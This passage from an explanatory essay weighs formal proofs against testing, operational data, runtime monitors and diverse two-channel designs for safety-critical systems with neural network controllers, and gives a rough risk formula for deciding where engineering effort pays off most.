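Tighter bounds on the network can also save more time than its share of the computation suggests. The network took only about 10% of the time in the proofs by Ivanov and colleagues, yet tighter bounds on it were the main reason Verisig 2.0 completed one proof about 15 times as fast. Loose steering bounds presumably spread out the car's possible positions, which creates more cases to analyse in the laser model.

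### The case for testing, monitoring and data

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) that existing methods do not achieve provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components. They doubt that a neural network can even be "possibly perfect", because its failures are too easy to find. They also consider an absolute guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is uncertain.

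The proposed workflow starts with testing the whole system in simulation, followed by analysis of its learned parts. Engineers search for wrong decisions and for decisions whose explanations conflict with human judgement, and they run a formal verifier only when those searches find nothing more. Data from operation then help to improve the system, and monitors track both the network and the system around it.

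Their goal is a statistical guarantee of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε and δ are small. One proposed monitor groups recorded inputs into boxes according to how the network handled them. It accepts a new input that falls in a box of good decisions and rejects one that falls in a box of bad decisions. Suppose a box contains 300 independent inputs, all handled correctly. Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools they suggest, then gives 95% confidence that the error rate in that box is at most about 7%. A sharper calculation for samples with no errors gives 1%.

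Part of their argument is out of date. They put the limit for verifiers that use approximate bounds at about 10,000 hidden neurons, but the 2026 competition included a network with 138 million parameters. Networks usually have far more parameters than neurons, but the growth is still large. Their point about the environment still holds, and most of the table above supports it.

But a statistical guarantee also has a P(not A), because it assumes that future inputs follow the same distribution as the recorded ones. Reflective walls or yellow runway lines would violate that assumption, just as they would violate the assumptions of a proof. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with simulators, whose photorealistic images are not necessarily realistic. They also leave to future work how to combine the guarantees for individual boxes into one for the whole network.

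Testing also misses rare failures, as it did with the retrained highway network. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about 10⁻⁴, and cites an estimate that testing for the 10⁻⁹ per hour required of critical aircraft systems could take 114,000 years. A proof can in principle establish lower failure rates than testing can, but only if the chance of a false assumption is also that low, which nobody can currently show for most systems with cameras.

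The opposing case is therefore a strong argument about priorities but a weaker one for abandoning proofs. Data are the only way to learn that a hallway has reflective walls. Once the model includes the reflections, a verifier can check combinations of positions and reflections that no test would cover.

### Choosing where to spend effort

A team can write its remaining risk roughly as

R = u × q + m × h,

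where u is the share of trips through unproved states, q the failure rate on those trips, m the chance that an assumption is false and h the failure rate when it is. More solving reduces u, and tests give a better estimate of q. Better models and data from the real environment reduce m, while a fallback that works when the assumption is false reduces h.

In the earlier example, suppose a week of computing would halve u from 5% to 2.5%. If tests have already shown that q is at most 0.1%, the computing would remove at most 0.0025 percentage points of risk. A week of measurements that reduced m from 1% to 0.8% would remove about 0.07 points, over 25 times as much. But if q were 20%, the computing would remove 0.5 points and would be the better choice. These estimates will be crude, but they often need to be right only to within a factor of ten.

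The first step is usually to sample the unproved states, because it takes little computing and can change the decision. If the team finds real failures, it should repair the controller before buying more computing. If it finds none, tighter bounds may be useful but are less urgent.

A few runs in the real environment should also come early. If the racing-car team had made ten runs in the uncovered hallway, each with a randomly chosen verified controller, they would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one crash, given the observed crash rate. The ten runs would have taken 70 seconds of driving, while the proof for a single controller took about 53 hours of computing. Such runs can quickly reveal a bad assumption, though they can't establish a low failure rate.

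A simple second system can sometimes reduce the risk more than either better proofs or more data. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems in which either of two channels can bring about a safe state. The work grew out of the UK's Sizewell B nuclear plant, where a complex software system and a simple hard-wired one can each shut down the reactor.

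Engineers can't normally multiply the failure rates of two such channels, because both tend to fail in the same difficult situations. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply the failure rate of the complex channel by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, which doesn't depend on the situation because it is a fixed property of the design. If a neural network fails on one demand in 1,000, and a proved monitor has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most one in 100,000.

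The two probabilities can be multiplied if their values are known, but an assessor's doubts about them may be linked. The highway monitor, for example, uses the same positions and speeds as the network it guards. A one-in-1,000 chance that a shared sensor assumption is false could by itself add as much as one in 1,000 to the risk, 100 times the product. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which software processed faulty sensor data badly and had no independent backup. A team in this position would probably gain more from a separate sensor for the monitor than from a tighter proof of either channel.

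A team should get a better solver first when it already has a more realistic model that its current solver cannot handle, when an opponent can choose the inputs, or when the unproved states are common and have no safe backup. Otherwise, the team can collect data from the real environment, widen the input region to include what it finds, and run the verifier again. If the verifier then returns "unknown" for states where tests find no failures, a more exact solver is worth the extra computation.
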